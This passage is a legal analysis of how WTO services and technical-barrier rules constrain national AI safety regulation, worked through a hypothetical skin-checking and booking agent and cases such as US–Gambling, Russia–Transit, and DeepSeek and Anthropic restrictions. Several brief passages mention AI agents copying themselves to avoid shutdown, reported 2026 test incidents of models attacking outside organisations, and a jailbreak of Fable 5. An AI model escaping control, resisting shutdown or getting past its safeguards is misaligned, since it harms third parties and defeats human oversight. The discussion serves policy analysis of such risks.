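Members agreed on rules for accountancy in 1998 but never brought them into force, and the Council has never adopted general rules for all sectors. Paragraph 5 provides an interim test.

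### The interim test

To win under paragraph 5, Country A would have to prove four things:

1. The rule is a licensing requirement, a qualification requirement or a technical standard.
2. It nullifies or impairs a commitment that Country B has made.
3. It fails at least one of the three criteria in paragraph 4.
4. Nobody could reasonably have expected it of Country B when it made the commitment.

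The pre-release test easily meets the first condition. GATS does not define the three terms, but South Centre's *Informal Note on Domestic Regulation* (2017) reproduces negotiating drafts that describe licensing requirements as the substantive conditions, other than qualifications, that a person or company must meet to get permission. The negotiators' definition of technical standards, which Sekine quotes, covers the characteristics of a service and how a company supplies it. Sekine concludes that the AI Act's human oversight duty could be a technical standard, and so could Country B's approval rule.

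The second condition is harder to meet. Country B's entry for medical services in mode 1 is "unbound", so Country B has made no commitment that the test could impair when the company sells advice from Country A. If the company opened a subsidiary in Country B, it could rely on the full commitment in mode 3. It could also rely on the commitment on data processing if Country B tested the booking function.

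Suppose that Country B requires a year-long clinical trial of the whole agent, including its booking function. A trial is a sensible way to find out whether the agent misses melanomas, but checking that it books the right clinic on the right day requires far less. Country A would have a good argument that the trial is more burdensome than necessary for the booking function. If Country B required only a hundred trial bookings, that argument would probably fail.

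The quality criterion does not fit every AI safety rule. A test of whether a general-purpose agent helps users make a poison, for example, protects other people and has little to do with the quality of the service the user buys. On a literal reading, almost any burden from such a test would exceed what quality requires, and the regulator would need an exception under GATS Article XIV.

The fourth condition protects regulators most. Country B licensed doctors in 1994, so a licence requirement for medical advice from a machine would hardly be a surprise. Country A again has a stronger case on bookings, because few people expected governments to test booking software. Country B could reply that if the words of a 1994 schedule cover new technology, as the ruling in the Chinese music case suggests, other governments should also have expected new rules for that technology.

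The condition is also harder to meet for newer commitments. A country that joined the WTO in 2024 made its commitments after the EU had agreed on its AI Act, when anyone could have expected licensing and testing. No government has yet won a WTO dispute under the interim test. The test is probably useful only against AI safety requirements that are both extreme and unusual.

### Licences written for people

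Suppose Country B's licence for health advice predates AI and requires a medical degree, a year of supervised practice and a pass in an oral examination. No AI agent can meet these conditions, however well it reads photographs. This is Chander's "Dr. AI" problem.

Country B could refuse every agent that gives advice from abroad. Refusing a subsidiary inside the country would be harder, because Country B has opened medical services in mode 3, and a licence that no software can obtain would look like a ban.

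Country B could instead require a licensed doctor to take responsibility for the agent's advice. According to Sekine, the negotiators defined qualification requirements as concerning the competence of natural persons, so the degree requirement would apply to the doctor. The duty to use a doctor would be a technical standard, because it governs how the company supplies the service, and Country B would have to explain why a doctor is needed. A degree is indirect evidence that a person can recognise a melanoma, while a regulator can measure an agent's accuracy directly by testing it on 5,000 photographs with known diagnoses. Country B's better argument is accountability, since a medical board can strike off a careless doctor but has no comparable sanction for a model. The company could offer insurance and a named medical director instead, though Country B could reasonably say that neither the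 insurer nor the director would have as much to lose as the doctor.

The most defensible choice is a separate licence for software, with published accuracy thresholds. Paragraph 6, which requires procedures to verify the competence of foreign professionals, would then matter only for people, such as the dermatologist the company sends to Country B for three months.

### The 2021 Reference Paper

After two decades without general rules under paragraph 4, some WTO members wrote their own, known as the Reference Paper. Canada and 66 other members announced the rules in December 2021, and they began to take effect in February 2024. Global Affairs Canada's *World Trade Organisation Joint Statement Initiative on Services Domestic Regulation* describes their entry into force as the WTO's first outcome on services in more than 20 years. By October 2025 the group had 72 members with 92.5% of world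 services trade, according to Bertola's *The WTO Disciplines on Services Domestic Regulation* (2025). The United States, the EU, China, Japan and Brazil are among them. India, Indonesia and South Africa were not on the list of participants that the WTO (2024) published when the rules took effect.

Each participant adds the rules to its own GATS schedule as additional commitments. The rules bind only the participants, but suppliers from every WTO member benefit. If Country B has joined and breaks the rules, Country A can complain even if it has not joined. Developing countries may delay particular rules for up to seven years, and least-developed countries need not apply any until they leave that category.

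For Country B's licensing body, the main duties would come to this:

| Duty under the Reference Paper | Consequence for the health agent |
| --- | --- |
| Publish the requirements and answer enquiries | The company can find out what the test measures before it applies |
| Give an indicative time for decisions and report on progress | A regulator can't leave a new version waiting without explanation |
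| Identify missing information and let applicants correct minor errors | A form written for doctors should no longer block an application silently |
| Give reasons for a refusal and allow a new application | The company learns whether the agent failed on accuracy or on paperwork |
| Charge reasonable fees that do not in themselves restrict supply | Country B can charge for the test, within limits |
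| Decide independently of any supplier of the service | Dermatologists who compete with the agent should not decide on its licence |

The independence duty matters if Country B delegates testing to its medical association, whose members may lose patients to the agent. Under a footnote, the duty concerns how an authority reaches and administers its decisions and does not prescribe a particular administrative structure. The association could therefore keep running the tests if it set up a panel without competing interests. Afghanistan accepted a stricter duty when it joined the WTO, promising to separate its regulators from the service providers they govern.

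Many of the duties have qualifications such as "to the extent practicable". The Paper's lack of a general rule against unnecessarily burdensome requirements is a bigger limitation. The WTO's summary describes the rules as "largely limited to procedures". The company could use the rules to get a prompt and reasoned decision, but they would be little help in challenging a test that was far too hard, even if it was fair and transparent.

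The interim test probably still applies to countries that have joined the WTO's *Reference Paper on Services Domestic Regulation*. The test lasts only until rules under paragraph 4 enter into force, and a participant could argue that it has lapsed because the *Reference Paper* describes itself as an elaboration of GATS pursuant to that paragraph. That argument looks weak, because paragraph 4 gives the task of developing those rules to the Council for Trade in Services, while the Paper came from a group of members who accepted it as an extra commitment.

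Like most of Article VI, the Paper applies in sectors where a country has made commitments. Country B has opened medical services in modes 2 and 3, so the company could argue that the Paper covers the sector even for advice given from abroad. If that argument succeeded, Country B would have to handle the company's application properly, but it could still refuse to allow any cross-border advice.

### When the AI comes inside a product

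If the company in Country A sells a handheld skin scanner, the TBT Agreement becomes relevant. It applies only to goods, and covers mandatory rules on product characteristics, voluntary standards, and procedures for checking that a product meets either of them (conformity assessment). If the scanner sends photographs to a server in Country A for analysis, the TBT Agreement and the GATS may both apply. *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* (고, 2026), a Korean study of the EU AI Act's conformity assessment, cites *Canada–Periodicals*, in which the Appellate Body held that one measure can fall under the goods and services agreements at once.

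The same requirement faces much closer scrutiny in the scanner than in the online agent:

| Issue | Online agent (GATS Article VI) | Scanner (TBT) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the limits apply | Mostly in sectors that the country has opened | All products |
| How strict a rule may be | Country A must also prove that nobody could have expected the rule | No more trade-restrictive than necessary for a legitimate aim |
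| International standards | They count when a panel assesses a country that applies them | The country must normally base its rule on them |
| Draft rules | Participants in the Reference Paper publish them for comment where practicable | The country must notify drafts that may significantly affect trade and depart from international standards |

Legitimate aims under the TBT Agreement include health, safety, national security and the prevention of deception. A country may not make its testing procedure stricter than necessary to give it adequate confidence that the product complies. In *Russia–Railway Equipment*, the panel linked the permitted strictness to the risks that a non-compliant product would create. A high chance of a missed melanoma would justify an independent laboratory test, while a toy that guesses the user's mood might need only its maker's declaration of compliance.

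The difference between the treaties is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a false all-clear harms a patient just as much whether it comes from a website or a scanner. But governments accepted the TBT rules for all goods and never agreed on an equivalent for services, so a regulator has more freedom over a model that runs on a server than over one sold in a device.

### The AI Act in the TBT committee

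The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO under the TBT Agreement in November 2021, while the text was still open to comments from other members. It listed consumer protection, health and safety, quality and harmonisation as the aims. The notification covered AI both inside and outside physical products, which was more than the EU's obligations on goods required. In trade talks, the EU has argued that services rules cover electronically delivered content and software. The notification does not commit it to the opposite view, but it gave other governments a forum for raising concerns, and the services side of the WTO has no equivalent.

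In March 2022 China raised the EU's draft as a specific trade concern, the committee's procedure for questioning another member's rule. It argued that the definition of an AI system was too broad and objected to giving authorities access to source code. The EU replied that its definition followed the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and that authorities would need a reasoned request to see any code. China later also questioned the conformity assessment procedures and the size of the fines.

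China also objected that training data could never be "free of errors and complete", as the draft required. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". Others also found the original wording too strict, so it is hard to know how much China's objection influenced the change. The committee cannot rule on complaints, and governments often continue the discussion privately. By mid-2025 members had notified more than 500 measures on digital products and raised concerns about roughly one in ten.

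The Korean study argues that several conflicts remain. Its author, a Korean trade ministry official writing in a personal capacity, doubts that regulators can explain the reasons for their AI rules well enough for other governments to comment, because the systems are opaque. This seems overstated. Country B can announce that a model must find 95 out of 100 melanomas without knowing how the model recognises them, and doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

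Country A's case is stronger on the question of who checks compliance. Under the AI Act, suppliers of most systems for listed uses, such as hiring, assess their own compliance, which is about the lightest form of conformity assessment. Products such as medical devices usually need an outside certifier designated by an EU government. A company in Country A may then have to pay for a second set of tests in Europe, even if a competent laboratory at home has already done the same work. The certifier may also get access to the trained model, which raises a separate problem of trade secrets.

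### Which standards a regulator could use now

Country B would be safest if it could base its test on an international standard. Under the TBT Agreement, a technical regulation is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it pursues a legitimate aim and accords with a relevant international standard. The panel in *Australia–Tobacco Plain Packaging* required a close connection between the regulation and the standard, so Country B could not qualify for the presumption just by borrowing a few definitions.

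A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had published 37 AI standards by August 2025 and was working on 47 more. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and an auditor can certify a company against it. Others cover terminology and risk management. For the scanner, Country B could also use two established medical device standards, ISO 14971 on risk management and IEC 62304 on software development.

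A company could meet all of these standards and still sell an agent that misses melanomas, because they mainly concern how the company works and none sets a minimum accuracy for reading photographs of moles. Country B could rely on them for the company's management and records, but would have to set the accuracy threshold itself and be ready to defend it. Standards for services in general are also less developed. APEC's *Services Domestic Regulation* (2024), a report for a forum of Pacific Rim economies, found that analysts had studied licences and qualifications extensively but left technical standards "largely underexplored".

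To qualify under either treaty, a standard must also come from a body that is open to all WTO members. A test that a dozen governments agreed among themselves would not qualify, and neither would the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. ISO and the IEC are open in principle, although few countries from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia take part in their AI committee.

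A country may depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aim, and the EU may need this exception. Companies that follow the EU's own harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the AI Act, and those standards must respect European values and fundamental rights. 고 warns that the Commission could breach the TBT duty to use international guides if it found the ISO standards too weak on those points and imposed its own specifications. The EU would have a reasonable defence, since a standard for managing AI systems does little to prevent a hiring program from rejecting older applicants. Its defence would be weaker if it replaced an ISO method for measuring accuracy with a slightly different European one.

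### When the model changes after the test

A certified lift usually changes little from one year to the next, but 고 describes an AI system as a "moving target" that keeps learning after release. 고 sees a dilemma for the EU. If it rarely requires a new assessment, its certificate gives too little confidence, but if it requires one after every small update, the procedure becomes stricter than the TBT Agreement allows.

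The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", such as a change to the system's architecture or intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned in advance, and that the original assessment covered, do not count. 고 doubts that providers can foresee how a system will develop. That is a fair criticism of systems that keep learning from their users, but the model in most commercial agents stays the same until somebody replaces it, and the company knows the date of the replacement.

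Model replacement is a serious problem for testing rules. If Country B's test takes four months and the company changes its model every three, users in Country B will never have the current version, and the one they have may miss more melanomas than the version in use in Country A. If one certificate instead lasted for ever, the company could pass with a careful model and then switch to a cheaper one.

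Country B could get most of the protection at a lower cost by testing every new version on the same secret set of photographs. A version that did at least as well as the last could go on sale within days, and only a worse result or a new function would lead to a full assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of AI medical devices get approval for a plan of future changes. Because this alternative exists, Country B would struggle to defend a four-month test of every update to the scanner, though under GATS it could probably keep that test for the online agent.

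The secret photographs would not catch every change. The agent may start to fail because a clinic has redesigned its booking page or the underlying model's developer has altered it without telling the company. Country B could require its licence holders to report such failures and to use a fixed version of the model.

### Accepting other countries' tests

A company that sells in forty countries would prefer to pass one test. The TBT Agreement requires a country to accept foreign test results whenever possible if it is satisfied that they give equal assurance, and encourages mutual recognition agreements. A laboratory in Country A could test a scanner against Country B's accuracy threshold and send Country B the results, so the two countries need not agree on how accurate a scanner should be.

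GATS Article VII allows Country B to recognise safety tests from Country C but does not require it to. If Country B does so under an agreement, it must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to join that agreement or negotiate a comparable one. If it does so on its own initiative, it must let any other member show that its tests deserve the same treatment. These duties do not depend on Country B's schedule, so Country A can invoke them even for medical advice in mode 1, where the interim test does not help it.

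Country A would still have to show that its tests are as good as Country B's, which could be difficult if it has no AI testing body. A group of rich countries could recognise each other's laboratories while other countries struggled to qualify. GATS forbids recognition that amounts to discrimination between countries, but Country B can reasonably refuse recognition to a country that has no testing laboratory.

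Governments have done more to recognise people's foreign qualifications than foreign tests of software. At their June 2026 meetings, WTO members agreed to hold a workshop on recognising foreign professionals' qualifications (WTO, 2026). Some digital trade agreements have begun to cover AI. According to Azevedo's *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (2024), the agreement between the UK and Singapore goes furthest, with provisions on technical standards and opportunities for joint testing. Such cooperation does not oblige either country to accept the other's test results, so a company in Singapore may still need to have its system tested again in Britain.

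## Safety, public order and security exceptions

If a panel finds that a Country B rule breaks a commitment, Country B can still defend the rule under an exception. Under the general exceptions in GATS Article XIV, the panel checks whether the rule is necessary and whether the country applies it fairly. The security exception in Article XIV bis has neither check, but it covers only a few situations. In the health case, most of the rules that need an exception are about bookings.

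### The aims that Article XIV protects

The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, to which GATS is an annex, lists five grounds in Article XIV. Two concern taxes. The other three could cover most rules on AI agents:

| Paragraph | What the rule must be necessary for | Possible AI rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Protecting public morals or maintaining public order | A ban on apps that undress people in photographs |
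| (b) | Protecting human, animal or plant life or health | A minimum accuracy for agents that check moles |
| (c) | Securing compliance with other laws, including those on fraud, privacy and safety | A duty to log every payment an agent makes, so that police can trace fraud |

The panel in *Gambling* defined public morals as a community's or nation's "standards of right and wrong conduct". A government therefore doesn't have to show that other countries share its standards. In *EC–Seal Products* (2014), a dispute over goods, the Appellate Body accepted that the EU could ban seal products because Europeans objected to how hunters kill seals, although other countries freely allow the sale of these products. The EU's ban on "nudification" apps would be much easier to defend.

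A footnote limits the public order exception to cases where there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to one of society's fundamental interests. Antigua complained that the gambling panel had never checked whether such a threat existed. The WTO's Appellate Body replied that the panel did not need to make a separate finding because it had included the footnote in its definition of public order. The footnote doesn't apply to morals or health, so a government that can rely on either of those exceptions will usually do so.

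Some of the EU's prohibitions fit several grounds for an exception. The ban on reading workers' emotions could protect morals, if Europeans think it wrong for a machine to judge an employee's mood, or it could help enforce privacy law. A complaining government might suggest that the EU allow the practice when workers consent. The EU could answer that employees can hardly refuse a request from their employer, and that answer seems sufficient.

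Paragraph (c) also requires the law being enforced to comply with GATS. Country B can't justify a ban on agents as a way to enforce the ban itself. It could instead cite its ordinary fraud law and show that payments by agents make fraud harder to trace.

### How a ban passed the necessity test

The word "necessary" appears in all three paragraphs. The WTO judges treated it as an objective standard, so a minister's statement that a law is necessary is only a piece of evidence. A panel proceeds in four steps:

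1. It asks how important the country's aim is.
2. It asks how much the rule contributes to that aim.
3. It asks how much the rule restricts trade.
4. If the complaining government has proposed a less restrictive measure, it compares the two.

A rule does not have to be indispensable to pass, but it must be much closer to indispensable than to merely helpful.

The United States defended its ban on remote betting by citing organised crime, money laundering, fraud, underage gambling and harm to health. The panel found evidence for all of these concerns except organised crime, because the United States had offered no concrete evidence that remote betting was especially vulnerable to it. The panel recognised that the ban severely restricted trade, but it accepted that remote betting posed particular problems because bets were fast, numerous and nearly anonymous, new operators could start up easily,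 and gamblers played alone.

The panel still ruled against the United States at this stage because the United States had refused Antigua's invitation to negotiate. The Appellate Body reversed that ruling because negotiations have an uncertain result, so a panel cannot compare them with an existing law. Antigua had proposed no other alternative that the panel accepted as comparable, so the American ban passed this stage.

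Under the ruling, Country B would have to show that its rule is necessary in light of the first three steps, but it would not have to list and refute every conceivable alternative. Country A would have to name a specific alternative, and Country B would then have to explain why it isn't good enough. An alternative doesn't count if it is merely theoretical, breaks WTO law, or would burden Country B with prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties. It must also achieve Country B's chosen level of protection.

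A comment on the ruling, prepared for the American Law Institute's project on WTO case law, points to an apparent contradiction in this approach. Suppose a rule costs foreign companies US$1 billion a year and prevents one wrong booking. The rule would fail if a panel weighed its costs against its benefits, but it would pass if Country B may insist on preventing every wrong booking and no cheaper measure would do so. Panels have mostly avoided the problem by concentrating on alternatives, and a complaining government is usually better off proposing a good one than arguing that the aim isn't worth the cost.

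### How the same ban failed the chapeau

A rule that passes the necessity test must also satisfy the chapeau, the opening words of Article XIV. A country may not apply the rule in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where like conditions prevail", or to a disguised restriction on trade in services.

The US Interstate Horseracing Act appeared to let people bet by telephone or online on races in other states, through American operators, wherever both states allowed it. The United States argued that this civil statute could not repeal the criminal ban by implication. The panel was not persuaded, and the WTO's Appellate Body left that finding in place without deciding whether the Act really allowed such bets. The United States lost because it had the burden of proof and had left the question in doubt.

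It also lost partly because it denied discriminating at all and never argued that any difference in treatment was justified.

The panel had also relied on the fact that American prosecutors had convicted an Antiguan operator while apparently taking no action against three American companies that took remote bets. The Appellate Body rejected this reasoning because a handful of cases is weak evidence without the total number of operators, the general pattern of enforcement and the reasons for each decision. It also allowed the panel to compare remote betting only with other remote betting, since remote betting may need its own rules. By the same reasoning, Country B could regulate software differently from doctors where software creates a distinct risk.

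In *EC–Seal Products*, the EU's ban served public morals but failed the chapeau, partly because the EU had done more to help Inuit hunters in Greenland use an exemption than it had done for those in Canada. Governments often add exemptions to make a ban acceptable at home, and a foreign government's lawyers will look for these first.

### Country B bans health agents that act alone

Country B's original rule lets the company keep booking appointments if a nurse approves each one, and it probably breaks no commitment. After a newspaper reports a death from melanoma, Country B could replace that rule with a ban on health agents built to act alone, even if their makers offer to add a human reviewer. Because Country B has fully opened its market for bookings, the ban would look like a zero quota there, and Country B would have to justify it.

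Protecting health is an important aim, but the newspaper story is weak evidence for the ban on bookings. If the agent told the patient that her mole was harmless, the error was in the advice, which Country B could already restrict without an exception. To defend the ban, Country B needs evidence about bookings, for example that agents put urgent patients in slots six weeks away or send them to clinics that don't treat skin disease.

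Country A would then propose human review as the less restrictive alternative. It would suggest a nurse who can work from either country. Suppose that a trial gave these results:

| Who makes the booking | Errors per 1,000 urgent bookings |
| --- | --- |
| The agent alone | 12 |
| A clinic receptionist, as under the ban | 8 |
| The agent, with a nurse who checks carefully | 3 |
| The agent, with a nurse who approves almost everything | 11 |

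The case depends on how attentive the nurses are in practice. If they check carefully, the ban fails, even if Country B says it wants no errors at all, because the ban leaves eight errors and the alternative would leave three. If they approve almost everything, the ban passes, because review would protect patients less well than the ban does. A nurse who has confirmed 400 correct bookings that day may approve the next one without reading it. Country A could improve its proposal by limiting how many bookings a nurse handles in an hour and by planting false ones to see whether she notices.

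Country B could also reply that it cannot supervise nurses in Country A, where its inspectors have no powers. This is a better argument than one about the company's expenses, since an alternative counts as unavailable only if it burdens the regulating country too heavily. But Country B could plant the false bookings itself and suspend any company whose nurses missed too many. This would cost far less than sending inspectors abroad, so the argument would probably fail unless companies had been caught cheating.

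The next test would be the chapeau. Hospitals in Country B may use software that rebooks missed appointments without asking anyone. If the ban exempts "hospital administration systems", Country A will compare the exemption to the horse racing law. Country B should then make the fallback argument that the United States left out. It could say that it can revoke its hospitals' licences and inspect them at any time, whereas the foreign company has no licence or premises there. That might justify supervising the company more closely, but hardly a total ban.

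Country B would face a similar problem if it waived human approval only for agents from countries whose regulators share incident reports. It could argue that the reports help it protect patients, but Country A would propose that companies send the reports directly. Country B would also have to apply its criterion consistently. In *Argentina–Financial Services*, the panel faulted Argentina for treating some countries as cooperative before they had exchanged any tax information. If Country B gave Country C a waiver for promising to send reports next year, it could not easily refuse Country A a waiver for having sent no reports so far.

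### Severe risks that nobody can measure yet

Country B can count wrong bookings, but it has no comparable data on some of the risks that worry AI researchers most. A general-purpose agent might help a user make a dangerous virus, or copy itself to other computers and keep running after its developer tries to stop it, and nobody knows how likely either event is.

The WTO treaty on food safety and animal and plant health has a clause for such uncertainty. When scientific evidence is insufficient, a country may act provisionally on the information it has, as long as it seeks better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. GATS has no equivalent. Its Article X requires members to negotiate on emergency safeguards, but these normally provide temporary relief from a surge in imports. The talks had also made virtually no headway by 2014 (Adlung 2014, *Export Policies and the General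 Agreement on Trade in Services*).

GATS has no precautionary clause, but it has less need for one than the food safety treaty, which otherwise requires countries to base their measures on a scientific risk assessment. Article XIV of GATS contains no such duty. Decisions on the equivalent exceptions for goods also allow for some uncertainty. In *EC–Asbestos*, the Appellate Body allowed governments to rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. In *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007), it accepted that a government can show that a measure contributes to its goal by reasoning from hypotheses that have been tested and are supported by enough evidence. It gave action against climate change as an example of a policy whose results take time to appear.

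Country B can also choose a very high level of protection, such as accepting practically no risk of an AI-assisted epidemic, and a panel may not tell it to accept more. The panel will still want evidence that the risk exists. The United States did not have to justify its wish to keep organised crime out of betting, but it did have to show that organised crime was connected to remote betting, and it failed to do so.

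No WTO ruling has settled how much evidence a government needs to justify a trade restriction aimed at preventing a disaster that has never happened. Qualified researchers might estimate the yearly chance of catastrophe from a certain kind of agent at anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and a panel of three trade specialists cannot work out who is right. If the panel demanded a past catastrophe as proof, governments could use the exception only after the harm it is meant to prevent, but if it accepted any imaginable danger, they could ban any new software.

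A sensible panel would probably ask Country B to describe how the harm would occur and to show that existing models can do some of the steps. For the virus, Country B could present tests in which the agent gave novices correct instructions for six of nine laboratory procedures. Evidence that the agent had once answered a biology question wouldn't be enough.

Country A would probably propose testing before release, user monitoring and a duty to switch off a dangerous agent. These are good alternatives for most risks, because a regulator can see failures and correct them. They are weaker where a single failure could kill thousands of people. If Country B has chosen to accept only near-zero risk, Country A must show that its alternatives come equally close to zero, which will be hard when nobody can measure the risk.

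That gives governments a lot of freedom, so the chapeau becomes the main safeguard against abuse. If Country B bans foreign agents because they might help someone make a virus, but lets a domestic company sell one with the same abilities, the ban will fail. Country B could also voluntarily borrow from the food safety treaty by having its law expire after three years unless a review renews it, and by funding research in the meantime. A panel would then have less reason to suspect protectionism.

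### What the agent incidents of 2026 could prove

Governments defending restrictions on AI agents have better evidence than they had a year ago, because OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their models attacked outside organisations. A complaining government can hardly argue that the danger of an agent breaking out and harming third parties is theoretical. The disclosures would also help a regulator meet the public order footnote's requirement that the threat be genuine.

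The two incidents would be less useful for showing that the threat is common. Both happened in tests, and a regulator would need to know how many tests ran without an incident. A panel might recall that the WTO's Appellate Body refused to infer a pattern of enforcement from evidence about five betting companies. The incidents also don't show that a particular rule would help. They support a duty to test powerful agents in sealed environments and report any escape, but they would do little to justify the ban on booking agents, because a system that can reach only clinic calendars and one patient's card has far fewer ways to cause damage.

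Companies' own statements can also be evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 2026) says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards, is probably not possible for any provider at present. Country B could quote this to show that a supplier's safeguards leave some risk. Country A could quote the same document to argue for a less restrictive alternative, because it describes several layers of safeguards with thorough monitoring, and a rule that Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks.

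### The security exception

Article XIV bis lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action concerns services that supply a military establishment, concerns nuclear materials, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Separate paragraphs let a country withhold information whose disclosure would harm those interests, and carry out its duties to the United Nations on peace and security. A country that uses the exception for its own security must inform the WTO's Council for Trade in Services as fully as possible.

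Unlike Article XIV, Article XIV bis has no chapeau and largely lets a country judge for itself what is necessary. There is disagreement over who decides whether one of its three situations exists. The goods treaty, GATT, has a security exception in nearly the same words, and Ukraine brought the first case that produced a ruling on it. According to the panel report, the WTO's *Russia* (2019), Ukraine had been unable since 1 January 2016 to send goods to Kazakhstan by road or rail across its border with Russia. Russia argued that a panel has no jurisdiction over the matter once a country invokes the exception.

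The panel disagreed. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019), it found that the exception is "not totally 'self-judging'" and that a panel must check objectively whether the country meets its requirements. Judges can establish as a fact whether there is a war or an emergency. The panel described an emergency as armed conflict, latent conflict, or serious tension or instability in or around a state, and said that ordinary political or economic disputes don't qualify on their own.

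A country may largely define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measure must be at least plausibly connected to them. Russia met these conditions because of its conflict with Ukraine. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, calls it unusual that the panel found no breach.

The United States maintains that the whole exception is self-judging. On its reading, the words "which it considers" govern everything that follows, including whether there is an emergency, so a panel can only note that a country has invoked the exception. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* suggested in 2019 that the United States and Saudi Arabia might have to rethink this position in their own disputes. The United States kept its position, but in December 2022 panels rejected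 its security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, and of a rule that goods from Hong Kong had to carry the label "Made in China", because they found no emergency of the required gravity. The United States rejected the findings and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members left to hear appeals.

The panels' reading fits the text better. If each country could decide for itself whether it was at war, the list of three situations would serve no purpose. But the American position also rests on the practical point that few governments would change a policy they consider vital to their security because a panel found it unjustified. *Security exceptions under the GATS*, a legal commentary, proposes that members agree on what essential security means and on procedures for invoking the exception. That would help with honest disagreements, though members have little incentive to limit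 themselves in advance.

Whichever reading is right, the exception is poorly suited to concerns about uncontrolled AI. An agent that escapes its developer's control is dangerous, but it is an emergency in relations between states only if a government sent it or refuses to stop it. Country B would have to rely on Article XIV to justify measures against that risk.

### DeepSeek, TikTok and WeChat

Few of the restrictions on DeepSeek need the security exception. The exemption for government purchasing probably covers Australia's ban on using DeepSeek on government devices, and Italy, which acted on privacy grounds, would rely on Article XIV(c). A national security ban on private use would be harder to defend in a country that has committed to open data processing to cross-border supply (mode 1).

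Whether a country could justify banning DeepSeek under the security exception would depend on its relations with China. Taiwan, a WTO member, could point to years of Chinese military pressure. A country whose only quarrel with China concerned tariffs could not show an emergency in international relations. The ban would also need a plausible link to security. Users' conversations may go to servers in China, where the state could demand them, and a panel would probably accept that as a link. This argument doesn't work for a company that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs the model on its own computers, because the data stays there. A government would need a different reason to ban that use, such as evidence that the model writes insecure code when asked about certain topics.

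In 2020 the US administration, citing national security, ordered downloads of TikTok and WeChat blocked and told TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to sell its American operations. China raised the orders at the Council for Trade in Services on 2 October, together with India's ban on Chinese apps (Monicken, *China accuses U.S. of violating WTO rules in TikTok, WeChat moves*, 2020). China's representative called the measures "clearly inconsistent with WTO rules" (TechCentral, *China says US TikTok, WeChat bans break world trade rules*, 2020).

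India had the stronger security defence. Indian and Chinese soldiers died in a clash on the two countries' Himalayan border in June 2020, and India announced its ban on Chinese apps two weeks later. A panel applying the Russian ruling would probably find that there was an emergency, and would then ask only whether blocking the apps had a plausible connection with India's security. The worry that Chinese companies held data on millions of Indians would probably be enough.

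The United States could cite only tension with China and a national emergency that its president had declared under American law. The 2022 rulings suggest that a panel would find this insufficient. The United States could then invoke Article XIV, arguing that it was protecting American users' privacy. China could propose that the apps instead store American data in the United States under outside supervision, and the United States would have to explain why that was inadequate.

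China did not start a formal case. Bermingham reported in the *South China Morning Post* that experts expected a countersuit if it did, because China blocks many foreign apps and websites. American judges questioned the government's case against the apps, and the next president withdrew the orders in June 2021. The WTO complaint produced no ruling on whether fear that a foreign government could access data can justify closing a market.

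### American export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the order to a researcher at Amazon who had found a jailbreak in Fable 5 that might help attackers. Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other companies' models could do the same. On 26 June the government let a list of trusted American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June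 it lifted the remaining restrictions. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the original order had also shut out cyber defenders from partner countries.

American lawyers disagree about whether using a model from abroad is an export. The weights stay on American servers, and the foreign user gets, in Reddie's words, "access to capability rather than possession of technology". An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that neither the statute nor the regulations establish that access counts as an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law.

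Under GATS, answering a user in Paris from a server in the United States is clearly trade in services, but the treaty puts almost no limits on the US government if it stops that trade. Adlung explains that the market access, national treatment and most-favoured-nation obligations protect the services and suppliers of *other* members. Anthropic is an American supplier, so neither it nor France on its behalf can use these obligations against the US government. The obligations also don't protect Anthropic's French customers from that government.

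The MFN rule does not protect foreign users either. The United States may not favour British suppliers over French ones, but it may let British hospitals use an American model and refuse it to French hospitals. GATT, by contrast, generally prohibits bans and quotas on exports of goods. When the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, China challenged the restrictions under that rule in December 2022. The United States therefore needs an exception to stop the export of a chip, but usually needs none to cut off foreign users of a model that runs on the same chip in the United States.

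Foreign-owned companies do have some protection. If their host country has opened mode 3 without limits, it may not cap the number or value of services they sell to customers abroad. The panels in *Mexico–Telecoms* and *China–Electronic Payment Services* both read mode 3 this way. For example, the company in Country A could move its servers and staff to a subsidiary in Country D and run the health agent from there. If Country D then banned the subsidiary from serving patients in Country B, Country A could complain.

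Governments may not have realised what they were promising. Adlung looked for a schedule that reserved the right to restrict exports and found none. In a sample of sectors, members left about a third of their mode 1 entries unbound, but almost none of their mode 3 entries.

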